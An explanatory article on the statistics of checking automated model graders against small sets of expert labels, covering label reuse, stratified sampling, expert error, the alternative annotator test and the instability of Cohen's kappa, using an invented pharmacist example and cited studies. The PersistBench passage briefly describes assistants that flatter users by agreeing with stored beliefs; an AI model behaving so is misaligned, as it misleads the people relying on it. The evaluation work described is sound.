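# Weighting automated graders by their agreement with a small set of expert labels: methods and statistical pitfalls

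## What the graders and the expert labels are each for

An automated grader is an AI model that uses a fixed prompt to give a verdict or score on another AI system's output. Evaluators rely on these graders because one test run can produce thousands of answers, more than their staff can read. They also ask qualified people, such as doctors or lawyers, to mark a small share of the same answers. These marks, called expert labels, are the reference that the graders should match. When graders disagree, evaluators often give more weight to the ones that match the experts more often. How much this helps depends on how many labels there are and what the evaluator has already used them for.

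### Why models grade models, and why experts still matter

Ordinary code can mark some outputs, such as a program that either passes its tests or doesn't. But a summary, a piece of medical advice or a conversation with someone in distress has no single correct string to compare against. According to *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, by the AI developer Anthropic, code is fast, cheap and reproducible but brittle when a valid answer takes an unexpected form; models can grade open-ended answers but need calibration against people; and people set the standard but are slow and expensive.

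*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) found that a model with a single rubric in several cases matched or beat nonexpert human graders at less than a thousandth of the cost. Experts cost even more than nonexperts. *Evaluating Multimodal LLMs for Inpatient Diagnosis* (Bassett, Rouillard and colleagues, 2026) compared ten AI models with ward doctors at a South African hospital, which needed more than 10,000 evaluations. Panels of two specialists, which cost about $40 per case, scored 330 diagnoses, and a jury of three models scored everything.

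Medical studies that use automated graders often involve very few experts. *A Scoping Review of LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare and the MedJUDGE Framework* (Li, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) covered 49 such studies. Thirteen had no human evaluators, and the rest had a median of three. Even *MedHELM* (2025), a broad suite of medical tests for which 20 clinicians rated responses, checked its jury of models on only part of two benchmarks.

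Several graders may be better than one because single graders have biases. Ba, Mancenido and Pan (2026), in *Can We Trust This Evaluation?*, list some that earlier research documented: a preference for whichever answer comes first, a preference for text from the grader's own model family, and verdicts that change with the wording of the prompt. If different models have different biases, a vote should cancel some of them. There is also no obviously best grader to use instead, since *Who Judges the Judge?* (2025) found that the performance of single graders varied widely from task to task. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found agreement with experts between 66% and 96% across 13 studies, with panels of graders near the top of the range. This is only mild support for panels, because the studies covered different tasks and the panels may have had easier ones.

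For *DistressBench*, Rein, Oathout and colleagues (2026) assembled 718 conversations in which a user discloses suicidal thoughts or self-harm, along with 6,901 yes-or-no criteria for a good reply. They ran 25 models three times each, and a panel of three graders decided the more than 500,000 resulting verdicts by majority vote. Clinicians labelled responses to 75 of the conversations, producing 2,908 consensus judgments, equivalent to about half a percent of the verdicts behind the published scores. On this labelled set, the panel reached a Cohen's kappa (agreement beyond chance) of 0.73 with the individual clinicians, who reached 0.64 with one another.

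### Five graders, 5,000 outputs, 60 labels

One invented case will serve from here on. A team has 5,000 answers from an assistant that advises people about medicines, and each answer either passes or fails. Five automated graders mark all 5,000. A pharmacist has time to label 60, which the team draws at random. Here is how the first grader, Grader A, compares with the pharmacist:

| | Expert: fail | Expert: pass | Total |
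|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader A: fail** | 9 | 9 | 18 |
| **Grader A: pass** | 3 | 39 | 42 |
| **Total** | 12 | 48 | 60 |

Accuracy is the share of answers on which Grader A and the expert labels agree. They agree on 9 + 39 = 48 of 60, or 80%. Failure is the "positive" class because the team is looking for failures. Sensitivity is therefore the share of truly failing answers that the grader catches, and Grader A caught 9 of 12, or 75%. Specificity is the share of truly passing answers that the grader passes, and Grader A passed 39 of 48, or 81%. Prevalence is the share of all answers that truly fail, which is 12 of 60, or 20%.

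Accuracy alone can mislead. A grader that passed every answer without reading it would also agree with the pharmacist on 48 of 60 answers, giving it the same 80% accuracy but a sensitivity of zero.

The other trouble is that 60 is a small number. Another random 60 would give a somewhat different table, and the standard error measures how much a figure typically moves from one sample to the next. For a proportion *a* measured on *n* independent items it is

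√(*a*(1 − *a*) / *n*).

With a true accuracy of 80% and 60 labels, the standard error is √(0.8 × 0.2 / 60) = 0.052, or about 5 percentage points. In roughly 95 of 100 such samples, the grader's measured accuracy would fall within two standard errors of the true value, between about 70% and 90%. A second grader that matched the pharmacist 51 times instead of 48 would look five points better but might well be no more accurate. To halve the standard error, the team would need 240 labels, four times as many.

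The sensitivity estimate is even less certain because it uses only the 12 failing answers. The same formula gives a standard error of √(0.75 × 0.25 / 12), or about 12.5 percentage points. Catching one more failure would have raised the estimate from 75% to 83%.

### The right verdict and the right average

"The graders agree with the experts" can mean that they match on each item or only on average, and evaluators often confuse the two. A team needs the right verdict on each item when somebody will act on it, for example by blocking an answer or sending a transcript to a reviewer. It needs only the right average when it wants to publish a figure such as the assistant's failure rate or compare it with last month's. A false alarm and a missed failure cancel out in an average, but both count as mistakes when the team needs individual verdicts.

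*PersistBench* (Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested for two kinds of failure in assistants that store memories about a user. "Leakage" is when a memory from one part of the user's life distorts an answer about another, and "sycophancy" is when stored beliefs lead the assistant to agree with the user when it shouldn't. One model graded both, and an annotator labelled a random sample of each. Readers can work out the counts from the published agreement rates.

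| | Leakage | Sycophancy |
|---|---|---|
| Failures caught | 17 | 25 |
| Failures missed | 3 | 6 |
| False alarms | 8 | 5 |
| Correct passes | 24 | 14 |
| Accuracy | 79% | 78% |
| Failure rate, by the grader | 48% | 60% |
| Failure rate, by the annotator | 38% | 62% |

The grader was about equally good at judging individual items in the two tasks. But its average was about 10 points too high on leakage and only 2 points too low on sycophancy, because its leakage errors were mostly in the same direction. The 10-point difference is still uncertain, because it comes from eight errors that raised the average and three that lowered it, which could be chance.

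A similar thing happened in *Damage Predicts Recovery* (2026), a study of compressed financial language models. Two graders agreed with a human labeller almost equally often, 91.4% and 90.0% of the time. When they disagreed with the labeller, the first was usually stricter and the second more lenient. Switching from the first to the second raised the scores by 4 to 15 points but did not reverse any of the study's significant comparisons between settings.

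If the rates in Grader A's table are exactly right, 1,000 of the 5,000 answers truly fail. Grader A misses 250 of these failures and raises 750 false alarms, so it gives 1,000 wrong verdicts and reports a failure rate of 30% when the true rate is 20%. Grader B, with a sensitivity of 40% and a specificity of 85%, is worse at judging individual answers. It misses 600 failures and raises 600 false alarms, for 1,200 wrong verdicts, but it reports the correct rate of 20% because the two kinds of error cancel exactly.

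A weighted vote between only A and B, decided at half the total weight, follows whichever grader has more weight, so A should have more weight when the goal is verdicts. If the team instead takes a weighted mean of the two reported failure rates, the best choice is to give B all the weight. Common voting schemes such as log-odds weights, which grow with a grader's accuracy, are meant to produce accurate verdicts and don't guarantee an accurate failure rate.

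B's errors balance only because 20% of the answers fail, so that balance is not a reason to keep B for averages. If both graders scored a weaker assistant that fails 40% of the time, with their sensitivity and specificity unchanged, B would report a failure rate of 25% and A would report 41%. Grading more answers doesn't remove this kind of error. With 5,000 verdicts for the original assistant, A's reported rate has a standard error of only about 0.6 points but is still 10 points wrong. The 60 expert labels give the right failure rate on average, but with a standard error of 5 points.

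The labels can also be used to measure the graders' bias and subtract it, as prediction-powered inference (PPI) does. This changes the best weights again. Once the bias is removed, a grader's usefulness depends on how closely its verdicts rise and fall with the expert's, so A is now better than B, with a correlation of 0.49 against 0.25. *Multiple-Prediction-Powered Inference* (Cowen-Breen, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) makes the same distinction between goals. Standard regression methods aim to predict each sample accurately, while the paper's own method aims to estimate a population average. The best mix of graders in that method also depends on the budget, relying on cheap graders when the budget is small and adding better, more expensive ones as it grows.

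A good panel average is therefore weak evidence about any single verdict. Ba and colleagues took the majority vote of 17 models on Chatbot Arena, a collection of paired answers, and found it wrong on 34% of items. Even in the half of the items where they estimated the vote to be least risky, the majority was wrong about 20% of the time.

### Sixty labels, five jobs

Back to the pharmacist's 60 labels. The team would like them to do all of the following:

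- improve the graders' prompts, either by showing where a draft prompt goes wrong or by serving as worked examples inside it;
- choose which of the five graders to keep;
- fit the weights that combine them;
- correct the average score over all 5,000 answers;
- validate the finished panel, that is, find out how good it really is.

In *A Finite-Calibration Regime Map for LLM Judge Panels*, Zhu, Xie and Rao (2026) split the human labels into three blocks: one for selecting and ordering graders, one for fitting the rule that combines them, and one for choosing among the fitted candidates. An extra grader may bring new information, but it also means there is more to estimate from the second block and more candidates to tell apart using the third. Writing prompts and computing a corrected average would also use labels from the same total.

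If the team splits its 60 labels evenly, each job gets 12. At a true accuracy of 80%, a validation on 12 labels has a standard error of 11.5 points, which makes it close to useless. The team is therefore tempted to use all 60 labels for every job. The central problem is that a label used for one job is no longer neutral evidence for the next.

Suppose all five graders have a true accuracy of 80% and make their errors independently. The team scores them on the 60 labels and keeps the best, which will score about 86% on average. The extra six points come entirely from selecting the luckiest grader. If the team then uses the same 60 labels to report that grader's accuracy, it will report about 86% for a grader that will get 80% on the remaining answers.

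Corrections have the same weakness. The jury that Bassett and colleagues used was about one point stricter than the specialists on a five-point scale, so they fitted a curve that mapped its scores onto the specialists' scores. They tested the curves by cross-validation, which repeatedly fits on some labels and checks on others, and then fitted the final version on all 330 labels. After that fit, the average gap between jury and specialists was zero by construction, as they note, so it would have been zero for a poor jury too.

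Prompt writing is easier to overlook because it may not produce a fitted number. For *Bloom*, an open-source tool that tests AI models for unwanted behaviour, Gupta, Fronsdal and colleagues (2025) sensibly labelled their 40 transcripts only after they had finished the grading prompts. Of the 11 models they compared as graders on those transcripts, Claude Opus 4.1 did best, with a rank correlation of 0.86 with the human scores. That figure is probably inflated, for two reasons. It is the best of 11 results on only 40 transcripts, and Gupta and colleagues say that Opus likely did well partly because they had refined the prompts around its failures during development, an advantage that labelling the transcripts afterwards would not remove.

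Using the same expert labels to select graders and to score them doesn't always inflate measured agreement much. Rein and colleagues picked their panel as the best of 455 possible trios. When they repeated the selection with some conversations held back and scored the winner on those, kappa fell only from 0.732 to 0.726. The trios all come from a pool of 15 graders, so they overlap heavily and give far fewer than 455 independent chances of a high score by luck. The clinicians had also supplied 2,908 judgments. Judgments from the same conversation are not fully independent, but they still provide far more information for choosing a panel than 60 single verdicts would.

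## Choosing which items experts label, and how many experts label each

The pharmacist's 60 answers were a simple random sample: each of the 5,000 answers had the same chance of selection, so averages over the sample need no adjustment. But most labels in such a sample go to ordinary items. A sample of 60 contains about 12 failures if the failure rate is 20%, but only about one if the rate is 2%. Teams therefore often label more of the items that look informative. This gives misleading results unless they know how likely they were to pick each item and take those chances into account.

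### Sampling by class or topic

A stratified sample splits the items into groups, called strata, and draws at random within each. The strata can be topics or a grader's existing verdicts. They can't be the true classes, which nobody knows before labelling. If stratum *j* holds a share π*ⱼ* of all items, and the grader matches the expert on a share *pⱼ* of those labelled there, its overall accuracy is estimated as

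Σ π*ⱼ* *pⱼ*.

Another way to get the same answer is to weight each labelled item by one divided by its probability of selection, so that an item with a 1-in-10 chance counts as ten items. These inverse-probability weights work for any design in which every item has a known chance of selection above zero. The chances can differ from item to item, as in *Anytime-Valid Empirical Likelihood Inference from LLM Annotations with Adaptive Human Auditing* (2026), which simulates a stream of 10,000 items with a target of 2,000 human labels.

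How the labels are divided among strata matters a lot. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, simulated audits of GPT-5.5 on a multiple-choice test with known answers, using the model's stated confidence to form the strata. With 200 labels, the typical error in estimated accuracy was 4.56 points when every stratum got the same number of labels, 2.46 when the numbers were proportional to stratum size, and 2.41 with the theoretically best split. Equal numbers were worse than not stratifying, since a simple random sample of 200 would have an error of about 2.8 points.

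Labelling equal numbers of items from each group is better for finding where a grader fails. In *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* (2026), human raters labelled 12 items from each of five parts of the study, and the grader matched them on 50 of 60. All ten errors were correct answers that the grader had rejected, mostly over wording or units, and all came from one benchmark. The overall 83% agreement therefore depends on how many items the sample included from that benchmark.

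Oversampling can also make one estimate more precise and another less precise. Suppose the team labels 30 answers that Grader A failed and 30 that it passed, instead of a proportional 18 and 42. It should find about 17 true failures instead of 12. The standard error for the share of A's fail verdicts that are correct falls from 12 points to 9. But the standard error for sensitivity rises from about 11 points to 13, because most of that uncertainty comes from the number of failures among the 3,500 answers that A passed, and the team now checks fewer of those.

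*Dear Algo* (2026), which describes a production search system, includes an audit of this kind. The audit oversampled the rarer verdicts among 48,876 records and applied inverse selection weights to any figure that combined verdicts. Its main figure, the share of "Relevant" verdicts that humans confirmed, did not need weighting because it came from a single stratum.

### Labelling the disagreements

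Having experts label only the items on which graders disagree can bias estimates of the graders' accuracy. Medical laboratories face the same problem with "discrepant resolution", in which they run a further test only on samples where a new test and the reference test disagree. The US FDA's 2007 *Statistical Guidance on Reporting Results from Studies Evaluating Diagnostic Tests* gives special attention to the problems with this practice, and the review *Diagnostic test evaluation methodology* notes that it is typically not recommended because its estimates are biased. *Clinical Performance of a Fully Integrated Sample-to-Answer Multiplex PCR Respiratory Panel* reports a third test on 86 discordant results. The third test agreed with the new system on 55 of them, but the study deliberately left all the results unchanged.

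The bias is easy to see with two graders that give pass-or-fail verdicts. When they disagree, exactly one is right, so their accuracies on the disagreements add up to 100%, however good both are overall. The expert also never sees the items that both get wrong. Such shared mistakes are common. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, found that all nine graders were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items.

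*Damage Predicts Recovery*, the study of compressed financial models, handled this properly. Its two graders, DeepSeek and Claude, judged 3,000 responses and disagreed on 252. One author labelled all 252 disagreements and 252 of the 2,748 agreements without seeing either grader's verdict. Each labelled disagreement therefore represents one response, and each labelled agreement represents 2,748 / 252 ≈ 10.9 responses. The published percentages imply that the author sided with DeepSeek on about 147 of the disagreements and with Claude on about 105, and accepted the shared verdict on about 238 of the labelled agreements.

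| Accuracy estimated from | DeepSeek | Claude |
|---|---|---|
| The 252 disagreements only | 58% | 42% |
| All 504 labels, unweighted | 76% | 68% |
| All 504 labels, weighted | 91.4% | 90.0% |

On the disagreements alone, Claude appears less accurate than chance, and log-odds weights would treat each of its votes as evidence for the opposite grade. With the proper sampling weights, the two graders are nearly equally accurate. The 14 agreements that the author rejected represent about 153 responses that both graders got wrong. DeepSeek alone was wrong on another 105, so a review limited to disagreements would have missed about 60% of DeepSeek's errors.

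Unequal weights have a cost, because a few heavily weighted labels can swing the result. The usual measure is the effective sample size, the number of equally weighted labels that would be about as informative:

(Σ*w*)² / Σ*w*² = 3,000² / (252 × 1² + 252 × 10.9²) ≈ 298.

By this measure, the 504 labels are worth about 298. But the formula is a rule of thumb that ignores differences between the strata. The labels here are actually worth about 425, because the heavily weighted agreements are nearly all correct and so vary little.

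In return, the study compared the two graders very precisely. They can differ in accuracy only where they disagree, and the author labelled every such case. DeepSeek's lead of 1.4 points therefore has no sampling error for these 3,000 responses. A random sample of 504 responses would have included only about 42 disagreements, giving the lead a standard error of about 1.2 points. Labelling all the disagreements is a good way to choose between two graders, but a team that also wants to know how accurate they are needs to label some agreements.

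Even then, a small sample of agreements can miss many errors. Ding and Wu (2026), in *On the Reliability of CyberGym Evaluation*, had one model classify 1,507 software-security tasks twice, looking for flaws in the task materials. Experts settled the 107 tasks on which the two rounds differed, and reviewers checked 90 of the 1,400 on which the rounds agreed, oversampling the rarer classes. The reviewers found two errors (2.2%), both in an oversampled class, so the weighted rate is only 0.85%. But in the largest class they checked just 40 of 1,134 tasks and found no errors, which is compatible with an error rate as high as 7.5%, or about 85 tasks.

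### Several outputs from one source

The formulas so far assume that each item brings separate evidence. Often it doesn't. If 60 labelled answers come from 12 conversations, five from each, a grader that misunderstands one conversation may get all five of its answers wrong. For groups of equal size *m*, where ρ is the correlation between results within a group, the effective sample size is

*n* / (1 + (*m* − 1)ρ).

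With ρ = 0.5, the 60 labels carry as much information as 60 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 20 independent labels, so the standard error of an estimated accuracy of 80% grows from 5 percentage points to 9.

In *Prompting is not enough*, Modenesi, Lin and colleagues (2026) had 7,566 labelled segments of speech from medical consultations, but these came from 21 recordings of only 19 patients. One behaviour that the graders were meant to detect appeared in 126 segments, which formed only 10 continuous stretches of talk from six patients. Modenesi and colleagues concluded that they had too few independent examples to assess any grader on that behaviour.

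They calculated error bars with a bootstrap that resamples whole patients. In each of 1,000 rounds, they drew 19 patients at random with replacement, kept every segment from each patient drawn, and recalculated the result. The spread across rounds shows how much the result depends on which patients were in the study. Resampling single segments would make the error bars too narrow. When labels are set aside for a final check, all of a patient's recordings should likewise go on the same side of the split. If the items come from only a handful of sources, such as patients, even this bootstrap is unreliable, and the remedy is to label items from more sources.

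### When the expert is wrong

Experts also make mistakes. Suppose that they err at a rate *e*, independently of the grader, and that there are only two possible verdicts. The grader then matches the expert when both are right or both are wrong, so a grader with true accuracy *a* appears to have an accuracy of

*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

At *e* = 10%, a 90% accurate grader looks 82% accurate, and a perfect one looks 90% accurate. Two experts who each err 10% of the time would also agree on 82% of items, so a grader that scores 82% may be doing as well as another expert would.

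Expert errors that are independent of the graders' errors shrink the measured differences between graders but don't change their order. If the pharmacist mislabels 10% of passing answers and 10% of failing ones, a grader that is 90% accurate would appear to score 82%, and one that is 80% accurate would appear to score 74%. These errors lower measured sensitivity and kappa more when failures are rare. If 20% of answers truly fail, 26% get a "fail" label and nearly a third of those labels are wrong, so a perfect grader would seem to catch only 69% of failures.

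Errors that experts and graders share are worse, because they can reverse the graders' ranking. The pharmacist might, for example, rely on an outdated dosing rule and so mislabel 10% of answers. A grader that has learned the same rule and makes exactly the same mistakes, but no others, would have a true accuracy of 90% and a measured accuracy of 100%. A better grader, with a true accuracy of 95% and errors independent of the pharmacist's, would have a measured accuracy of 86%. More labels from the same pharmacist would make the team more confident in the wrong grader.

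At a minimum, experts should not see the graders' verdicts, which might sway them. They also should not use AI help. The audit in *Where Do LLM Ensemble Gains Come From?* flagged one of its 60 cases for this reason. Asking experts for evidence also helps; Ding and Wu, for example, required reviewers to cite the relevant code. None of these steps removes a belief that a whole profession holds and that also appears in the models' training text.

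### A second expert or more items

Sixty labels could cover 60 answers once, 30 answers twice or 20 answers three times. Labeling new answers gives a more precise estimate of how often a grader matches an expert. For a grader that is right 90% of the time and experts who err 10% of the time, the standard errors are 5.0, 5.8 and 6.6 percentage points respectively. Repeat labels average out the experts' errors, but they don't reduce the sampling error from which answers were drawn. *Dynamically Allocating Evaluation Effort for Model Ranking* (2026) argues against repeat labels for this reason, since differences in difficulty between answers also add noise.

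Repeat labels do reduce bias, though. A majority of three such experts errs on only 2.8% of items, so the grader that is 90% accurate would appear to score 88% instead of 82%. The bias matters little for choosing between graders as long as the errors are independent, and labeling more items then helps more than repeating labels. A team that wants to publish a grader's accuracy needs some second labels to estimate how often its experts are wrong. A dozen would give the rate of agreement between experts with a standard error of about 11 percentage points, which is enough to reveal a badly defined task but not to correct the grader's score.

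Involving more than one expert also makes the result less dependent on one person's standards. If one pharmacist labels all 60 answers and is stricter than most colleagues, that strictness biases all 60 labels in the same direction, so labels are grouped by expert just as answers are grouped by conversation. *Improving Reproducibility in Evaluation through Multi-Level Annotator Modeling* (2026) found that allowing for raters' habits raised the best number of raters from 40 to 100 on one dataset and from 9 to 20 on another. Those datasets contain subjective ratings, and pharmacists probably differ less, but splitting 60 different answers among three pharmacists requires no more labels than giving them all to one.

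### The alternative annotator test

If experts disagree among themselves, a fair question is whether a grader does about as well as one of them would. Calderon, Reichart and Dror (2025), in *The Alternative Annotator Test for LLM-as-a-Judge*, turned this into a statistical procedure, the alt-test. It needs at least three human annotators and between 50 and 100 items, and works as follows:

1. Leave out one annotator. On each item, check whether the grader or that annotator better matches the remaining annotators. A tie counts for both.
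2. Work out the share of items on which the grader did at least as well, and the share on which the annotator did.
3. Test whether the grader's share is higher than the annotator's share minus an allowance, ε, for the lower cost of automated grading. Calderon and colleagues suggest 0.2 for experts, 0.15 for skilled workers and 0.1 for crowd workers.
4. Repeat for every annotator, with a correction for running several tests. The grader passes if it beats at least half of them.

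The allowance is generous. Suppose three experts label 100 items, and each does better than the grader on 15, worse on 5 and equally well on 80. The grader does worse than each expert three times as often as it does better, yet it passes with ε = 0.2, but fails with ε = 0.1. In Calderon and colleagues' experiments, nearly every model passed when ε was above 0.3 and nearly every model failed when it was below 0.05, so a reported pass means little without the value of ε.

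Lopsided labels can also let a bad grader pass. On one task, 89% of items had the top score, and a grader that always gave the top score would have passed because of all the ties. The proposed fix weights each item by the inverse frequency of its class, which reduces the effective sample size, as unequal weights usually do. With 12 failures and 48 passes, the 60 items would have an effective sample size of about 38.

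Teams can also misuse the test by running it many times. *Rubric-Based AES with LLM Ensembles* (2026) applied it to 5,787 combinations of model, prompt and grading criterion, and 2,423 passed. At least one combination passed for 90 of the 103 criteria. But the study tested about 56 combinations per criterion, so some of the 90 may have passed by luck. The study describes its search for the best combination as an upper bound.

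The original test requires the same annotators to label every item. *AltRA-Test* (Omar, Dror and colleagues, 2026) lets different people label different items, as long as each item has at least three labels. The test repeatedly swaps one human label per item for the grader's and checks whether agreement within the group falls by more than a small margin. About 100 items are often enough. Omar and colleagues advise against using it when agreement beyond chance among the humans is below 0.2, since a grader that answers at random can pass when agreement is below 0.1. On an image dataset with known answers, the test passed 8 of the 9 model-and-prompt combinations that were at least as accurate as the humans, and none of the 36 that were less accurate. Omar and colleagues note that every test that relies on human labels is limited by biases that humans and models share.

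The team with 60 labels has too few for either test. At three labels per item, it could cover only 20 items, and 100 items would take 300 labels. For teams with a single expert, Calderon and colleagues offer a variant that treats the expert's labels as correct and compares the grader with non-experts. The team could ask a few pharmacy students to mark the same 60 answers and then test whether the grader matches the pharmacist more closely than the students do.

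## Measuring agreement with Cohen's kappa

Many published studies report a grader's agreement with experts as Cohen's kappa. Kappa measures how much two raters agree beyond what their label frequencies alone would produce. This corrects a fault in accuracy, which can be high for a grader that always gives the most common verdict. But kappa depends on how common failures are as well as how good the grader is, and with a few dozen labels, changing one verdict can double it.

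### Working out kappa by hand

The formula is

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

Here *p*ₒ is the observed agreement, the share of items on which the two raters match. The chance agreement, *p*ₑ, is the share on which they would be expected to match if each assigned verdicts at random in its usual proportions.

Grader A and the pharmacist agreed on 48 of 60 answers, so *p*ₒ = 0.80. Grader A failed 18 of the 60 (30%) and the pharmacist failed 12 (20%). Two raters who assigned verdicts at random in those proportions would both fail 0.30 × 0.20 = 6% of answers and both pass 0.70 × 0.80 = 56%, so *p*ₑ = 0.62. Kappa is (0.80 − 0.62) / (1 − 0.62) = 0.18 / 0.38 = 0.47.

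A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more than chance, and a negative value means less than chance. The grader that passes every answer also has an accuracy of 80%, but its chance agreement is 80% too, so its kappa is zero.

Kappa also equals one minus the ratio of actual disagreement to the disagreement expected by chance, which for Grader A is 1 − 0.20 / 0.38. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) uses this version, which makes the weakness easier to see. When nearly every answer passes, the disagreement expected by chance is tiny, so dividing by it makes each mistake lower kappa sharply.

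Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability* compares kappa with several related measures. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses on a scale such as 1 to 5. Fleiss's kappa handles more than two raters, and Krippendorff's alpha also handles missing labels. Many studies describe the result with bands that Landis and Koch proposed in 1977, in which 0.41 to 0.60 is "moderate" and 0.61 to 0.80 is "substantial". *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1* notes that Landis and Koch acknowledged the bands were arbitrary.

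### The same grader at different failure rates

Suppose a grader catches 90% of failures and passes 90% of good answers. Its accuracy is 90% whatever the failure rate, but its kappa is not constant:

| Answers that truly fail | Chance agreement | Kappa | "Fail" verdicts that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.50 | 0.80 | 90% |
| 20% | 0.64 | 0.72 | 69% |
| 10% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 50% |
| 5% | 0.82 | 0.43 | 32% |
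| 1% | 0.88 | 0.14 | 8% |

The last column shows that the fall in kappa partly reflects a real loss of usefulness. When only 5% of answers fail, two out of three of this grader's alarms are false, which makes it much less useful to someone who has to follow up each one. But the grader itself hasn't changed. A worse grader, with a sensitivity and specificity of 80%, would have a kappa of 0.60 on a set where half the answers fail, which is higher than this grader's 0.43 on the set where 5% fail. Kappas from sets with different failure rates are therefore not comparable.

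*Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) reports that pairs of human annotators agreed on 68% of one set of questions, with a kappa of 0.27, and on 76% of another, with a kappa of only 0.14. Chance agreement, calculated from these figures, was about 56% on the first set and 72% on the second. In the second set, annotators judged whether an automated scorer's findings were correct, and they mostly said yes.

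Kappa can't distinguish good graders from bad ones when every human label is the same. *RewardBench* is a set of paired answers, one of which people preferred, and its standard loader for pairwise grading always puts the preferred answer first. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) point out in *Reliability without Validity* that the human label is then always "A", so every grader gets a kappa of zero. With the order randomised, the 21 graders they tested had kappas between 0.62 and 0.90.

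*How Usable Are Geospatial Foundation Models?* (2026) reports a kappa of 0.00 for two attributes, although two raters agreed on 13 of 14 items for one and on all 14 for the other. The formula gives the first zero if one rater used a single score throughout. The second zero can't be right. If both raters gave all 14 items the same score, chance agreement is 100% and kappa is 0 / 0, which is undefined.

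Kappas are easier to compare when they are measured on the same items. *SpecEval* (2025) had 60 labelled responses, and its kappas were low because most of those responses complied with the rules under test. The study compared the graders' kappas with those between human raters on the same responses, rather than judging them on an absolute scale.

### One verdict in fifty

Rare failures also make kappa unstable. Here are 50 invented answers of which the expert failed three:

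| | Expert: fail | Expert: pass | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grader: fail** | 1 | 3 | 4 |
| **Grader: pass** | 2 | 44 | 46 |
| **Total** | 3 | 47 | 50 |

The grader matches the expert on 45 of 50 answers and catches one of the three that the expert failed. Chance agreement is 0.08 × 0.06 + 0.92 × 0.94 = 0.87, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.87) / (1 − 0.87) = 0.23. If the grader had caught two of the three failures, kappa would be 0.46. If it had caught none, kappa would be −0.06. Changing two verdicts can therefore move kappa from "poor" to "moderate" on the Landis and Koch scale, while accuracy rises only from 88% to 92%. Correcting one of the grader's three false alarms instead would have raised kappa only to 0.29, so kappa depends mostly on the grader's verdicts on the three answers that the expert failed.

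A common approximation for kappa's standard error is

√(*p*ₒ(1 − *p*ₒ) / *n*) / (1 − *p*ₑ).

For Grader A's 60 labels, the formula gives a standard error of 0.052 / 0.38 = 0.14 and a 95% interval of about 0.21 to 0.74. For the 50 answers above, it gives a standard error of 0.042 / 0.13 = 0.33 and an interval from −0.40 to 0.87. The lower end of that second interval is impossible with these totals, because kappa would fall only to −0.07 even if all four of the grader's "fail" verdicts were wrong.

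The approximation fails for two reasons. It treats chance agreement as a known constant, but the team estimates it from the same 50 answers, so it moves whenever a verdict changes. It also assumes that estimates are spread symmetrically around the true value. *A Less Overconservative Method for Reliability Estimation for Cohen’s Kappa* (He, Baker and colleagues) reports that the spread is usually lopsided and shifts with the frequency of the labels, and that statisticians have not agreed on how to compute a standard error. A longer formula that lets chance agreement vary gives 0.23 instead of 0.33, but the interval is still symmetrical.

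A bootstrap that resamples the 50 answers avoids the formula. The one answer that both raters failed is missing from about 36% of the resamples, and kappa in those resamples is zero or slightly negative. The 95% interval runs from about −0.1 to 0.7. It at least contains only possible values of kappa, but it is too wide to tell a useless grader from a good one.

With so few items, the team can compute the bootstrap exactly instead of using random draws. Fifty answers can fall into the four cells in only 23,426 ways, and a computer can work out the probability of each. *Evaluation of Inter-Observer Reliability of Animal Welfare Indicators* compared the exact bootstrap with the ordinary one on data from nine farms. The two gave very similar intervals, and the exact version worked even when one cell was empty. Kappa's intervals were wide on every farm, including those with plenty of both labels.

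Bootstrap resamples can contain only the disagreements present in the original sample. If the grader and the expert agreed on all 50 answers, and both labels appeared, every resample for which kappa is defined would have a kappa of 1, and the interval would have no width. *Evaluation of Jackknife and Bootstrap for Defining Confidence Intervals* studied a different agreement index and found that both formula-based and bootstrap intervals missed the true value too often when agreement was nearly perfect.

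### An interval for a published kappa

PersistBench, the test of assistants with stored memories, checks its grader about as much as many benchmarks do. Pulipaka and colleagues reported a kappa of 0.57 between the grader and one annotator on 52 leakage items, and 0.54 on 50 sycophancy items, without intervals. We can calculate the intervals from the four cells given earlier. For leakage, observed agreement is 41 / 52 = 0.79 and chance agreement is 0.50, so the standard error is 0.057 / 0.50 = 0.11 and the 95% interval is about 0.35 to 0.80. For sycophancy, the interval is about 0.30 to 0.78. The approximation is reasonable here because both labels are common.

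These intervals range from "fair" to "substantial" on the Landis and Koch scale. They rule out a grader that guesses, but little else. They also don't account for errors by the single annotator.

*BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of German legal reasoning, had even fewer items. Its grader's kappa with human markers was 0.60 on 30 solutions written by people and 0.40 on 15 written by models. If passes and fails were about equally common, the standard errors would be roughly 0.15 and 0.24, so the difference is almost no evidence about whether the grader is worse at judging model-written work.

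Larger studies show how many labels a precise estimate needs. *MSI-Bench* (2026), a test of voice assistants, used 869 human labels and reported a kappa of 0.63 with an interval of 0.57 to 0.69. That interval is about as wide as 869 independent labels would give, but the labels covered only 458 criteria, often with two people judging the same one, so the real uncertainty is probably somewhat larger. *Swapping the Judge Changes the Ranking* (2026) compared five graders with human votes on about 4,000 pairs of answers. The median kappa was 0.22, with an interval of 0.19 to 0.24. The two cheapest graders agreed with the voters better than two larger models from one developer did. A study with 60 labels would have been very unlikely to detect that difference.

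### The dispute over the paradox

In 1990, Feinstein and Cicchetti called the combination of high agreement and low kappa a paradox. Statisticians still disagree about whether kappa is flawed or people misinterpret it. Papers on automated graders commonly use two replacements, both of which keep the form of kappa but change the term for chance agreement.

The prevalence-adjusted, bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) assumes that both labels are equally common, as *Fine-Tuning A Large Language Model for Systematic Review Screening* (2026) explains. With two labels, chance agreement is then always one half, and the formula becomes 2*p*ₒ − 1, which is the accuracy *p*ₒ on a different scale.

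The statistician Kilem Gwet proposed the other, AC1, and argued for it in *Computing inter‐rater reliability and its variance in the presence of high agreement* (2008). For two labels, its chance agreement is 2π(1 − π), where π is the average of the two raters' "fail" rates. This is at most one half and falls when one label becomes rare, whereas kappa's chance agreement rises. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* reports Gwet's view that the way kappa calculates chance agreement causes the paradox.

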